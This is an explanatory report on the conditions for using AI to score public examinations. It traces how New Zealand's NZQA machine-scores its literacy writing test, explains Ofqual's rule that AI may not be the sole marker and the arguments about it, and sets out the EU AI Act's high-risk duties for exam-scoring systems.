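# Conditions for using AI to score public examinations: data protection, equity and audit

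## How public exams are marked, and where machines come in

A public examination is a test that an outside body, the examination authority, sets and marks so that candidates in different schools face the same questions and the same standard. The authority also awards the results and is responsible for them. A certificate can decide who gets onto a course or into a job, so marks need to be consistent, and there must be a way to correct errors.

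Machines have marked multiple-choice papers for decades. When candidates write answers in their own words, trained people have mostly done the marking, comparing each answer with a mark scheme. Researchers have long worked on automating this too. *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper by Williamson that England's exam regulator Ofqual published in January 2026, separates two lines of that work. One scores short answers for whether their content is right, and the other scores essays, often only about 300 words long, for the quality of the writing. More recently, authorities have begun to use such software in high-stakes exams. New Zealand did so in May 2025 with a national writing test, and it has published enough about the system for an outsider to trace most of the steps in marking a script.

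### What hangs on the test

New Zealand's main school qualification is the National Certificate of Educational Achievement (NCEA), which students earn at three levels. To get it at any level, they must also meet a literacy and numeracy requirement, the "co-requisite". The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) sets and marks six assessments for this requirement, including Literacy Writing. The result is either Achieved or Not Achieved. Nearly half of the students who took part in 2025 were in Year 10, when most are 14 or 15, and a third were in Year 11, according to NZQA's *NCEA Co-Requisite Assessments* (2026).

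A student who fails Writing keeps the credits earned in other subjects but does not get a certificate. RNZ's *NCEA hurdle trips up 15,000 students* (2026) reports that about 10,000 Year 12 and 5,000 Year 13 students had credits but no certificate at the end of 2025 because they had not met the requirements in reading, writing or mathematics. Students can resit, and those who pass a co-requisite assessment need 1.3 attempts on average, but 2,687 students have tried Writing four times or more without passing. Until the end of 2027, students can instead earn 20 credits in other approved standards. The Ministry of Education says the dedicated assessments will be the only route from 2028. A wrong Not Achieved now usually delays a student by some months, but in 2028 it could leave a school leaver without the certificate.

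### One script's route to a result

Before a Year 10 student sits the test in May 2026, her school decides that she is ready and picks a date within a two-week window. The school also supervises the session, which most candidates finish in an hour. NZQA's *Assessment Specifications* (2026) require her to write two pieces of different types, such as a letter and a blog post, and at least one must be formal. The first runs to about 150 words and the second to 250 or 300. She also answers short questions on spelling, grammar and punctuation.

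Most students type their answers to the NZQA test, which is normally taken online. An authority that examines on paper has to scan the booklets, and software has to turn the handwriting into text before it can score anything. NZQA avoids that step by applying text scoring only to scripts that arrive digitally. However, an outside provider holds the typed responses, and NZQA staff have to download them by hand and clean the text, taking care, for instance, to keep the macrons on Māori vowels. ClearPoint, the consultancy that reviewed the system for NZQA, warned in its *AI Literacy Marking Tool Technical Review Report* (2026) that this cleaning could alter the source data and blur responsibility for it. Accurate scoring also depends on using the right version of each response, and ClearPoint's earlier *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026) had asked NZQA to get definitive data on which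 text was a student's final submission.

Authorities next remove candidates' names, usually replacing them with numbers, so that markers can't favour or penalise someone they recognise. In New Zealand, every student has a National Student Number, and the data that NZQA gave its outside reviewers included it. A number hides the candidate's identity from the marker but not from the authority, which needs the link to send out the result. It also does little to hide the identity of a candidate who signs their name in an answer, such as a letter.

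Then the scoring. Each piece of writing gets four marks, one for each of four elements:

- Accuracy: grammar, spelling, punctuation and sentence structure.
- Content: the quality of the ideas and how far the writer develops them.
- Language: whether vocabulary, tone and types of sentence suit the purpose and the reader.
- Structure: how the text as a whole hangs together.

Each mark runs from 0 to 4, and one piece can earn up to 16 marks in total, or 32 for the two together. NZQA's *Assessment Schedule* (2025) defines 0 as no evidence, 1 as minimal, 2 as weak, 3 as sufficient and 4 as strong. For accuracy, writing earns a 2 if its errors make the reader work to understand it, and a 3 if it is accurate enough to communicate clearly. Markers have no fixed error count to apply.

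People used to give all eight of these marks, but software now gives them first. Dong and Darr (2026) explain in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* that the 2026 engine uses a separate model for each question because the texts differ in length. Each model produces a score to two decimal places, such as 2.73 for content. Human marks are whole numbers, so any comparison needs a rounding rule. Common programming languages round 2.5 down to 2 but 3.5 up to 4. Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026), in *NZCER review of NZQA’s internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, thought this might be unfair to candidates, so they rounded every half up in their analysis.

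A second piece of software, Anthropic's general-purpose language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, screens each response for writing that is off topic or signals harmful intent. It awards no marks. Experienced human markers then mark a selection of the scripts, about 30% in May 2026, without seeing the machine's scores. NZQA's *Marking for Literacy, Numeracy, Te Reo Matatini me te Pāngarau* states that the human mark overrides the machine's where the two differ. The results get a final manual check before they leave the system.

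At this point our student has marks but no result. NZQA, not the markers, decides who passes, by setting a cut score once marking is complete. NZQA's *Official Information Act Request* (2024) describes four phases. Staff consider the test itself, then how the marking went, then how candidates performed, and then they settle the cut score. For Writing they use the Angoff method, in which judges estimate how a candidate who only just deserves to pass would do on each task. In the last phase staff also consider how possible cut scores would affect candidates' outcomes, so the cut score is partly a judgement about consequences. Because it is set after marking, NZQA has to use an expected cut score to pick out borderline scripts for human marking.

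Under the 2023 rules, a single mark could decide whether a candidate passed. In the first sitting, a candidate needed 23 of the 32 marks for writing and 30 of 42 overall. In the second, the short questions were worth 4 marks, which counted towards accuracy. A candidate needed 5 out of 8 for each of content, structure and language, 7.5 out of 12 for accuracy, and 25 out of 36 overall. Suppose a candidate got 3s for everything in both pieces except accuracy, where she got 2s, and 3 out of 4 on the short questions. Her total of 25 would be enough, but her accuracy total of 7 would be half a mark short, so she would fail. With one more mark for accuracy on either piece, she would have passed. Accuracy is also the element on which the 2026 engine agrees least with human markers.

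Students see their results through an NZQA login. The May 2026 Writing results were due on 20 July, nearly four weeks after those for Reading, according to Wellington College's *NCEA Literacy Reading Results available on Tuesday* (2026). Students who fail get a feedback report. The last step in most exam systems is an appeal, but the options here are limited. Candidates can ask for a review or reconsideration of other externally assessed NCEA standards, but NZQA's *NCEA reviews and reconsiderations* excludes the six co-requisite ones. A school that doubts a result can use a "results confirmation process", and the student can resit the assessment.

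### From pilot to the authority's own model

NZQA turned to machine scoring because Writing results took nine weeks, and schools wanted them sooner so that they could help students who had failed to prepare for the next sitting. In 2024 it ran a small trial on responses from May, then a large one on about 35,000 responses from September. The software rescored these scripts after people had marked them, and the candidates kept their human marks. The human and machine results matched in about 80% of cases.

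In March 2025 NZQA's chief executive, Grant Klinkum, set out the plan in an email that NZQA later released. He expected no cost savings in the short to medium term, because connecting the software to existing systems was expensive. He thought this test suited machine marking unusually well because its requirements are so tightly defined. He also thought it was too early to say how far the method could be used for ordinary end-of-year exams.

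The system went live that May. Klinkum (2025) reported in *Embracing AI in student assessments* that over 55,000 students sat the test. An outside vendor with more than 20 years in the business supplied the engine, which had been trained on human scores from three earlier sittings. The vendor's engine also did the live scoring in September 2025. NZQA's own small team of data scientists had built a model in 2024, and NZQA used it in 2025 for quality assurance behind the vendor's engine. In May 2026 the in-house model took over the live scoring, on a platform designed and built by AWS Professional Services, Amazon's consulting arm. NZQA intends to retrain the model before each major sitting.

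NZQA uses the name Automated Text Scoring for two different systems, so good results from one are not evidence for the other. Some public documents have also lagged behind practice. The published schedule for September 2025 labels the short questions "A" and the two pieces of writing "H", presumably for automatic and human, although software was giving the writing its first mark by then.

Schools and students got their results between 3.5 and 4.5 weeks sooner in 2025 than in 2024, according to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*. NZQA credits text scoring "and other process improvements" together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from text scoring alone.

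### Four kinds of machine scorer

How much an outsider can check depends a good deal on what sort of software does the scoring. Williamson sorts it into four kinds.

The oldest type of scoring engine is feature-based. Its designers choose what to measure, such as sentence length or the number of spelling errors, and the engine learns from human-marked responses how much weight to give each feature. A neural network trained on marked responses finds its own patterns, which are spread across so many internal numbers that even its builders cannot say why a response got a 3. A fine-tuned language model first learns from a vast body of general text, and the authority then trains it further on marked responses. A prompted language model is a general system, like the one behind ChatGPT, that works from written instructions without this further training.

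| Kind of scorer | Can an expert see why a response got its mark? | Same response, same mark every time? | Can the builder list all the training data? | Where bias can come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based engine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Human marking |
| Trained neural network | No | Yes | Yes | Human marking |
| Fine-tuned language model | No | Not necessarily | Only the marked responses | Human marking and general text |
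| Prompted language model | No | Not necessarily | No | General text |

With the first kind, an outsider who gets access can inspect the reasons for a mark. With the second, they can inspect the training scripts but not the reasons. With the third, part of the training data is hidden too. With the fourth, there is little to examine beyond the instructions and the output, and the company behind the model may change it without telling anyone. Getting access is a separate problem in every case, since scripts are personal data and a vendor may want to keep its formula secret. All four kinds can still be tested by running scripts through the scorer and comparing its marks with human ones. Williamson treats reliability as an empirical question for every kind, including the transparent one.

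New Zealand's own model belongs to the third kind. It builds on DeBERTa-v3-large, a relative of Google's BERT, which Ofqual's paper counts as a large language model. The table's "not necessarily" may be too cautious here, because a model that outputs a number instead of text will normally give the same number twice. Running the same scripts through it again would show whether it does. NZQA's *Official Information Act Request* (2025) describes the vendor's 2025 engine as "unimetric", rule-based and unlike ChatGPT. That sounds most like the first kind, but the description has too little detail to be sure. The screening model is of the fourth kind, though it does no marking.

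### What the machine is there to do

The same software can do three different jobs. As a primary marker, it gives the first mark, which stands unless somebody changes it. As a second marker, it scores a response that someone else is also marking, so that the authority can compare the two marks. As a checker of human markers, it looks for unusual scripts and for signs that a marker has become too harsh or too lenient, and passes these cases to a senior examiner, but it never supplies a candidate's mark.

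New Zealand has used machines in the first two roles. Klinkum described the plan to RNZ (2025) as "AI doing the first sweep of marking", which makes the live engine a primary marker. The in-house model was in effect a second marker during 2025. Ofqual does not accept AI as the sole marker and is keenest on the third role.

A machine used as the primary marker can easily become the only marker. NZQA later disclosed that people marked 20,128 scripts in May 2025, a little over 36% of the total. For most of the others, roughly 35,000, the machine's marks for the writing stood without any human judging it. NZQA describes text scoring as working alongside human marking, which is true of the system as a whole but not of how those students' writing was marked.

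Scoring a performance is also different from predicting a grade without one. A student who misses an ordinary NCEA exam through illness may get a "derived grade", and after a serious disruption NZQA (2024) could grant some school leavers up to five credits they had not sat for. In such cases the authority estimates what a candidate would have achieved or excuses the missing work. A scoring engine instead uses the candidate's own words to predict the mark a human would give. If it also used her school or past results, identical answers could get different marks, and the exam would no longer measure only what she wrote.

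### Who can impose conditions

The examination authority runs the scoring pipeline and is responsible for the results. An exam regulator, where there is one, decides what counts as acceptable marking. A data-protection regulator, such as New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, oversees how candidates' personal information is handled. Suppliers provide the testing platform, the scoring engine or the computers it runs on, and their duties to the authority come largely from contracts.

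The conditions on machine scoring come from statute, regulators' rules and professional standards, which differ in force. Statute, such as data-protection law, binds the authority, and a court can enforce it. A regulator's rules bind the bodies it regulates. Ofqual's General Conditions, for example, require criteria that assessors understand and apply accurately and consistently. Professional standards, such as the guidelines on automated scoring from the International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers, carry no penalty of their own, but they describe what competent testers do, and a regulator or a court may judge an authority against them.

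Countries divide the work of marking and regulating exams differently. In England, separate awarding organisations mark the exams and Ofqual regulates them. In New Zealand, NZQA marks the Writing assessment, issues the assessment rules, and commissioned the outside reviews of its own marking engine. Scrutiny in New Zealand therefore relies more on general law. Much of what the public knows about the first live sitting, including the number of human markers and the share of scripts they saw, came from responses to Official Information Act requests.

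## Whether exam rules allow a machine to award a mark

The first condition for using a scoring engine, however accurate, is that the rules of the exam allow software to award a mark. In England, an awarding organisation that used AI as the sole marker of a script would breach the conditions on which Ofqual recognises it. New Zealand had no such rule, and its authority made its own decision to adopt machine scoring.

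### What counts as an assessor

In England, the ban on AI marking follows from Ofqual's definition of "assessor", not from a rule that names AI. The General Conditions, as quoted in Ofqual's *Online standardisation of assessors*, require assessors to understand the marking criteria and apply them accurately and consistently, whoever the assessor, candidate or school is. Ofqual's *Section J*, which defines the rulebook's terms, describes an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking" and says this work involves using criteria to judge the level a candidate has reached.

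Under these rules, assessors do the marking and an assessor is a person who makes judgements, so software cannot be an assessor. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023), from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, gave colleges this explanation. Gateway applied the rule both to work that colleges mark themselves and to the papers it marks.

The ban depends on Ofqual's reading of the rulebook as well as on the text, because the wording is loose enough to allow two arguments against it, though both are weak. Unless the context suggests otherwise, "person" in the rulebook includes companies, so a testing company might claim to be the assessor and treat its engine as a tool. But a company can take responsibility for marking without showing that anyone has judged a particular candidate's answer. The entry on reliability also mentions inconsistent marking by "human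 Assessors", which could imply that some assessors are not human, but this argument relies on a single adjective.

In its 2024 policy paper, Ofqual also reserves the right to add, remove or amend rules, so an awarding organisation that wants to use AI as a sole marker has to persuade the regulator, but probably not Parliament.

The definition also covers reviews of marking, so using software to decide a candidate's request for a review, without a person looking at the script, would break the same rule.

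### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 update

Ofqual first took this position publicly in September 2023, when it wrote to every awarding organisation to confirm that using AI as the sole marker did not comply with its regulations. The letter interpreted existing rules and added none. In December 2023 Ofqual was less definite about remote invigilation (supervising candidates over the internet), saying that using AI alone was "unlikely" to comply.

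Ofqual (2024) gave its reasons in a policy paper that April. AI does not meet the requirement for human judgement in marking decisions. Bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how marks are decided could also make results unfair, and Ofqual did not want untested technology in a system that issues about 11 million certificates a year through some 240 awarding organisations. It accepted that AI could complement human marking and check its quality. It did not rule out AI as a sole marker, but would need more evidence that it was suitable. Ofqual had also launched an innovation service, through which an awarding organisation can ask for a view on an idea before using it widely.

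Williamson's working paper, published by Ofqual in January 2026, kept to this position but worded it in two ways. Williamson writes in some places that AI may not be the "sole" marker, and in another that it may not be the "sole or primary" marker, which would rule out a good deal more. Williamson also considers AI as a primary marker hypothetically, and accepts that there are principled arguments for allowing it under the right conditions. Ofqual's chief regulator, Bauckham (2026), was blunter that month, writing in *Ofqual boss* that AI showed promise for quality assurance and for training markers but was "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking.

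Ofqual published an updated version of the policy on 16 July 2026, at the request of the ministers for education, science and business. The business minister had not been among those who requested the 2024 paper, and the new version's summary has more about productivity and growth. Ofqual announced no change to the rule itself, writing that "our regulatory approach remains the same". Its notice appears in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a post by BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children.

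The 2024 permission still appears to be in force, so AI may support and check human markers but may not be the only marker. The industry's reaction fits this reading. RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* observes that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than seems possible under Ofqual's requirements. RM is adding AI marking to the platform it sells to exam boards, so it would have had good reason to announce any relaxation.

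### The case for a human marker

Ofqual has not set out its argument as a list, but its rules, its policy and Bauckham's article supply the steps:

1. A fair mark requires criteria that the marker understands, applies accurately and applies consistently.
2. Marking also requires human judgement.
3. Candidates must be able to challenge their marks, which means that somebody has to be able to explain a mark and answer for it.
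4. AI on its own cannot provide all of this, so it cannot be the sole marker.

Consistency is the weakest argument for keeping human markers. Some engines give the same response the same mark every time, and none of them gets tired. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, a reply to the July update, stresses that human marking is inconsistent too. The Association, a professional body whose members include exam boards and technology companies, argues that double marking, moderation and statistical monitoring exist because examiners tire and their standards drift. It says the question should be whether AI can make assessment more accurate, consistent and fair, not whether it is perfect. Ofqual can hardly dispute that human marking is inconsistent, since its own rulebook lists this among the things that make an assessment less reliable.

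This is a good answer to anyone who would reject AI merely because it makes mistakes, but a weaker answer to the sole-marker rule, because consistent marks can be consistently wrong. An engine that undervalues some type of answer will do so in every script that contains it, whereas a disagreement between two people at least alerts the authority that something may be wrong. Double marking and moderation, as exam boards have long practised them, are mostly ways of having one person check another. They show that a single human judgement is often not enough, but they don't show that marking can do without human judgement.

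In the Association's best example, software agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses. But the Association does not name the exam or say how hard the answers were to mark. The software passed responses to people when its confidence was low, so the example also supports dividing the work between people and machines. That arrangement would still break the English rule for responses that no person looked at.

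Whether a machine needs to understand an answer to mark it is harder to settle. Williamson writes that large language models lack true semantic understanding. A sceptic can reply that understanding matters only because it leads to the right mark. Chief examiners can't directly observe what human markers understand either, and they judge new markers largely by the marks they give. By this argument, an engine that gives the right marks as often as a new human marker lacks nothing that marking requires.

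A machine may lack the understanding needed to mark unusual answers. If a candidate makes a good point that the writers of the mark scheme did not foresee, a marker who knows what the criterion is for can give credit for it. The scripts used to train a model may have contained nothing similar, so the model could score the answer badly with no sign of a problem. This is a strong reason to have people mark unusual answers, provided the software can recognise them, but a much weaker reason to have people mark every routine answer.

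The rules also require the judgement to be human. It would be circular to justify this only by pointing out that the rules define a marker as a person. Bauckham's reason for the rule is that candidates submit to a standardised test on the promise that the result will be worth something, and they currently expect trained examiners to read their work. He thinks a marking system could be technically perfect and still fail if people did not understand it or know who was responsible for its errors.

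One reply to Bauckham is that people wrote the criteria, marked the scripts that trained the engine and set the cut score, so machine marks already contain plenty of human judgement. But none of those people read this candidate's answer. An engine trained on human marks predicts the mark a human marker would have given her. Whether a good prediction is enough depends on what an authority owes its candidates, which no accuracy figure measures. Bauckham's appeal to expectations is weaker, because expectations change. If an authority told candidates well in advance that software would mark their work, and most of them accepted it, that appeal would lose much of its force.

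In its 2024 policy, Ofqual asks for further evidence about AI as a sole marker, which suggests that it does not insist on a human judge as a matter of principle. But even if the results were good, Ofqual would have to rewrite its definition, which requires a person, before an awarding organisation could act on them.

Bauckham argues that when AI generates marks, it becomes much harder to explain or scrutinise them, and harder to know what rights a candidate has. One objection is that a candidate who thinks her mark is wrong wants the right mark more than an explanation of the wrong one, and an examiner can re-mark her script whether a person or a machine marked it first. On this view, the need to challenge marks supports a guaranteed human review, and a ban on machine marks goes further than necessary. Explanations still matter, as Bauckham suggests, because without one a candidate may not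 realise that she has grounds for a review, and so may leave an error uncorrected.

### Where the line falls in practice

Software may fill in a mark for content before an examiner opens the response, leaving her to accept or change it. It is unclear whether a script marked this way has a human marker.

An examiner who confirms a machine's mark meets the definition of an assessor if she reads the answer, applies the criteria and reaches her own view. If she accepts hundreds of marks with hardly a glance, she has not judged the scripts. The records could look the same in both cases, so any awarding organisation that relied on confirmation would need some way to show that its examiners were really marking.

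Williamson's wider wording adds to the uncertainty. If AI may not be the "primary" marker either, even a careful examiner might not be enough, because the AI would have marked the work first. The narrower reading looks better, since the 2024 policy refers only to a sole marker and a working paper doesn't change the rules. But an exam board would be unwise to build a national system on that reading without asking Ofqual.

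Williamson mentions other designs in which people second-mark all responses, second-mark some of them, or only monitor the statistics. How much human involvement is enough remains, in her words, "a key regulatory question". But some of these designs look plainly unlawful in England today. If people mark only a sample, the machine alone marks the rest. New Zealand's May 2025 sitting would have failed on this ground, since people marked only about 36% of the scripts.

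Software that only flags doubtful human marks is much easier to defend, because a person has already judged the response and another person decides whether to change the mark. Ofqual has encouraged this kind of use since 2024. If the software can replace a mark automatically, however, it decides the result. A script that only software has checked after the first human mark has not been reviewed in the rulebook's sense, because the definition of an assessor covers people who review marking. An awarding organisation might still be tempted to treat unflagged marks as reviewed. Relying on the single human mark is lawful as long as the rules for that exam don't require a second look.

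Multiple choice seems to break the rule altogether. JCQ, the council that represents the large exam boards, states that boards mark these papers with optical scanning software, so no examiner judges whether an answer deserves the mark. The conflict looks even sharper for vocational courses called Technical Qualifications, because Ofqual's *Marking and moderation (Conditions TQ9 to TQ10)* requires trained and competent assessors to carry out "all marking" that schools and colleges don't do themselves.

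In a multiple-choice test, the examiner makes the judgement when she writes the answer key and decides, for example, that B is correct. The scanner only applies her decision. Ofqual distinguishes AI from other computer marking in roughly this way. Following the government's definition, it treats a system as AI if it is "adaptive", which Ofqual takes to mean that it can go beyond the purpose its designers first gave it, and "autonomous", meaning that it can make decisions without a person in the process. Computer marking does not count as AI if human experts clearly set the marking matrices (the tables that fix which answer earns which mark) and the system cannot go beyond them.

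The argument that a person has already made the judgement and the software only applies it works well for multiple choice, and probably for a spelling question with a fixed list of acceptable answers. It works less well for essays, because even a feature-based engine takes its weights from past scripts, and nobody decided in advance that a given number of spelling errors and range of vocabulary should earn a 2. Since the engine doesn't adapt once its builders freeze it for a sitting, a supplier could argue that it falls outside Ofqual's definition of AI. The supplier would still have to explain which person judged the essay, because the rule about assessors applies to marking whether or not the software counts as AI.

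### When the authority gives itself permission

New Zealand has no separate exam regulator like Ofqual, so NZQA did not have to persuade one that software could be a marker. NZQA is a statutory body whose functions come from the Education and Training Act 2020. Its decision to use machine scoring appears to rest on those general functions, not on a provision specifically about machine marking.

NZQA's chief executive and board could still have stopped the plan, and so could the government, because NZQA is a Crown agent, a public body that must give effect to government policy when its minister directs it to. The Privacy Commissioner could have objected to the handling of candidates' data, and a court could have examined the decision if someone had brought a case, but neither approves marking methods in advance. NZQA had hired the outside reviewers and did not have to follow their advice.

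Under this arrangement, NZQA went from its first trial to live scoring in about a year, while English awarding organisations have faced the same rule since 2023. They may not use AI alone to mark live scripts, so they can't collect evidence from scripts marked that way. They can, however, run the software on scripts that people have already marked, as NZQA did in 2024, without affecting anyone's result.

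The drawback is that NZQA wanted to get results to schools sooner and also decided whether the evidence was good enough to go ahead. That doesn't make the decision wrong, but it means no independent body had to be convinced before tens of thousands of students received machine marks. Anyone who doubted the evidence had to find it and object afterwards. England has the opposite problem. Ofqual can refuse to allow machine marking indefinitely, and it has not published a standard of evidence that would oblige it to give approval.

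Exam boards that work in several countries have to deal with both approaches. Ofqual noted in 2024 that many awarding organisations work in more than one jurisdiction, some of them overseas, and may face different rules on AI in different countries. A board could therefore be allowed to use an engine on one country's essays but not on another's, even though the software and the questions are much the same.

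The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, but allows their use if suppliers and exam authorities meet certain legal duties.

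## What the EU AI Act requires of exam scoring

The AI Act applies directly in every EU member state. It bans a few uses of AI, leaves most others unrestricted, and imposes the most duties on a class in between, called high-risk, which includes exam marking. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, shows that the Act covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are established. An American testing company or an English exam board that sold its marking software to the Irish exam authority would therefore have to comply.

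### Why exam marking is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses of AI under eight headings. Point 3, on education, includes "AI systems intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes", according to the official text reprinted in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. Its three other items are admissions, placing students at the right level, and detecting cheating during tests. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* explains that education is listed because these systems can determine the course of someone's education and career, and so affect their ability to earn a living.

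A system's risk class depends on what the supplier intends it to do, so a very accurate scoring engine is as high-risk as a poor one. An engine that stops learning before the exam isn't exempt, because the EU's definition says that an AI system may adapt after release but doesn't require it to. A scanner that applies an examiner's answer key probably falls outside the Act because it infers nothing.

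The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to clarify which systems count as high-risk. The Commission published a draft in May, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). For AI that evaluates learning outcomes, the draft treats summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, as high-risk, but not formative evaluation, which helps a student improve. An engine that marks a mock exam is therefore high-risk if the result counts towards the final grade, but not if it is used purely for feedback.

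A national exam authority is unlikely to avoid the Act's requirements by arguing that it isn't a school, although the annex refers to "educational and vocational training institutions". The Commission reads this heading as covering systems used "in the context of" such institutions, and it lists awarding a qualification among the purposes of an evaluation. Its reading would even include software that people choose for private study, if the study leads to a credential that public authorities recognise. Coverage is less certain for a private certificate without such recognition.

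The guidelines are not binding. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but that national regulators are expected to follow the Commission's reading. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

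### Three systems and one exception

A system on the list escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. Under Article 6(3), this holds if the system does any one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of human work that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
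- It prepares for an assessment.

The supplier decides whether its system qualifies. The European Commission wants these conditions read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect people's rights.

An AI system used as the **primary marker** meets none of these conditions. Giving a score is more than a procedural task, and the engine starts before any human work is complete. Its mark is also more than preparation, because the Commission regards software that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case as playing a decisive role.

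An AI system that scores exams remains high-risk under the Act even if an examiner confirms every mark, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. Careful confirmation might satisfy the English rule, but it doesn't exempt the system from the Act's high-risk duties, which include human oversight.

**A tool that flags inconsistent markers** looks much more likely to be exempt. The Commission exempts very similar software, which tracks instructors' grading over time and raises an alert when one who has usually given high grades for an assignment suddenly gives low ones for similar work. A person then investigates and may change the grades. The Commission's reason is that the software examines decisions already made and doesn't change them itself.

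Whether the exception covers the tool depends largely on how it finds the inconsistency. A tool that compares examiners' average marks on a shared set of scripts fits the exception well. One that re-marks every response with a scoring engine and flags large differences may not. Under the draft, an exempt tool must not infer criteria from earlier decisions and propose a new assessment from them, and an engine trained on old marks does roughly that. Its supplier could argue instead that the tool improves finished human work, since the Commission accepts software that flags errors in such work. But the improvement must not change anyone's rights or legal position, and a corrected mark can turn a fail into a pass. The supplier's best reply is that the examiner, not the tool, changes the mark. That may persuade a court, but a cautious supplier would treat a re-marking engine as high-risk. A use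 of AI that Ofqual encourages would then carry the full set of high-risk duties in the EU.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exception. The Act takes its definition of profiling from data-protection law, where it means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. That person need not be a candidate. In one of the Commission's examples, a recruitment tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions loses the exception because it also evaluates the recruiters. A tool that reports unusual marks could therefore be exempt, while one that rates each examiner's reliability probably isn't. Annex III separately lists systems that monitor and evaluate people's performance at work, so the tool could also be high-risk on that ground if an authority used its ratings to choose next year's markers.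 The Commission's own example of tracking instructors' grading is close to profiling, and the final guidelines would be more useful if they explained why it doesn't count as profiling.

A re-marking engine may profile candidates too. It processes a candidate's script to assess how well she writes, which arguably evaluates her ability, and the Commission expects that AI systems used in education will often involve profiling.

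**A tool that transcribes handwriting** is the easiest to exempt, provided that people do the marking. The Commission treats turning scanned documents into text as a narrow procedural task, and it exempts text processing that helps staff organise admissions files. Transcription isn't profiling because it doesn't evaluate anybody.

The exemption can cease to apply when the text goes straight to a scoring engine. The Commission assesses connected components as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. This stops a supplier from dividing a high-risk system into parts that look harmless separately. If New Zealand's pipeline ran in the EU, the language model that screens responses for off-topic writing could also count as part of the scoring system, even though it awards no marks.

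Even with human markers, transcription can cause harm that the draft doesn't address. If the software silently corrects "recieve" to "receive" in a spelling test and examiners see only the typed version, the candidate gets a mark she didn't earn. Another candidate could lose a mark because the software misreads a letter. A supplier could still claim the exemption, because the Commission doesn't ask separately whether an exempt tool is risky. Showing examiners the scanned page would remove most of the problem.

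### What the supplier owes and what the authority owes

The Act divides duties between a "provider" and a "deployer". A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. An authority that buys an engine is normally only a deployer, but one that builds an engine for its own exams is both.

The provider must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to candidates' rights for as long as the system is in use, paying particular attention to people under 18. Its training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and it must check them for bias. An engine trained only on scripts from city schools might not meet this requirement if it were used to mark the whole country. The provider must also write technical documentation that lets a regulator assess the system, build in automatic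 logging, and design the system so that people can oversee and override it.

The engine must also be accurate enough for its purpose, and the provider must state its accuracy in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum figure, so a provider could truthfully report 80% agreement with human markers and argue that this was appropriate. An exam authority couldn't judge that argument from the Act alone.

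The deployer must use the system according to its instructions, monitor how the engine performs, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A junior administrator who could see a strange run of marks but couldn't stop their release would not meet this requirement. The deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell candidates that a high-risk system is helping to decide their results. Candidates may also have a right to an explanation.

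Before first use, public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. This has to describe:

- how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer
- who will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain

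An exam authority would have to consider, for example, how a scoring engine might affect candidates with dyslexia, and how it would correct results already sent to universities. The exam authority sends the outcome to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The exam authority can reuse relevant parts of its data-protection impact assessment. The EU's AI Office has to produce a template.

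| Duty | Authority buys an engine | Authority builds its own |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, data governance and technical documentation | Supplier | Authority |
| Built-in logging and stated accuracy | Supplier | Authority |
| Checking that the system complies, and declaring that it does | Supplier | Authority |
| Registering the system in the EU database | Supplier | Authority |
| Registering its use by a public body | Authority | Authority |
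| Competent human oversight | Authority | Authority |
| Keeping logs | Each keeps those it controls | Authority |
| Telling candidates | Authority | Authority |
| Rights impact assessment | Authority, if it is a public body or provides a public service | Same |

Under these definitions, New Zealand's authority would have been a deployer in 2025, when it used a vendor's engine, and would have become a provider as well in May 2026, when it switched to its own model. Hiring Amazon's consultants to build the platform wouldn't have changed that, because a provider can have someone else do the development.

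A buyer can also become a provider without intending to, if it puts its own name on the engine, modifies it substantially, or gives a high-risk purpose to a general system that wasn't high-risk. An authority that prompted a general chatbot to mark essays would become a provider in the third way. It would then be responsible for the documentation and risk management for a model whose training data it had never seen.

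The amended Act gives such an authority limited help. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the original provider to hand over documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and allow technical access for testing. But the provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An AI company can specify this in its terms of use, so an authority should read them before it runs a trial. Without the company's help, the authority may be unable to comply with the Act.

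### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, the Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply to exam scoring. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them with the Omnibus, which appeared in the EU's *Official Journal* on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. The duties will now apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, so the summer exams of 2028 will be the first main season under the rules.

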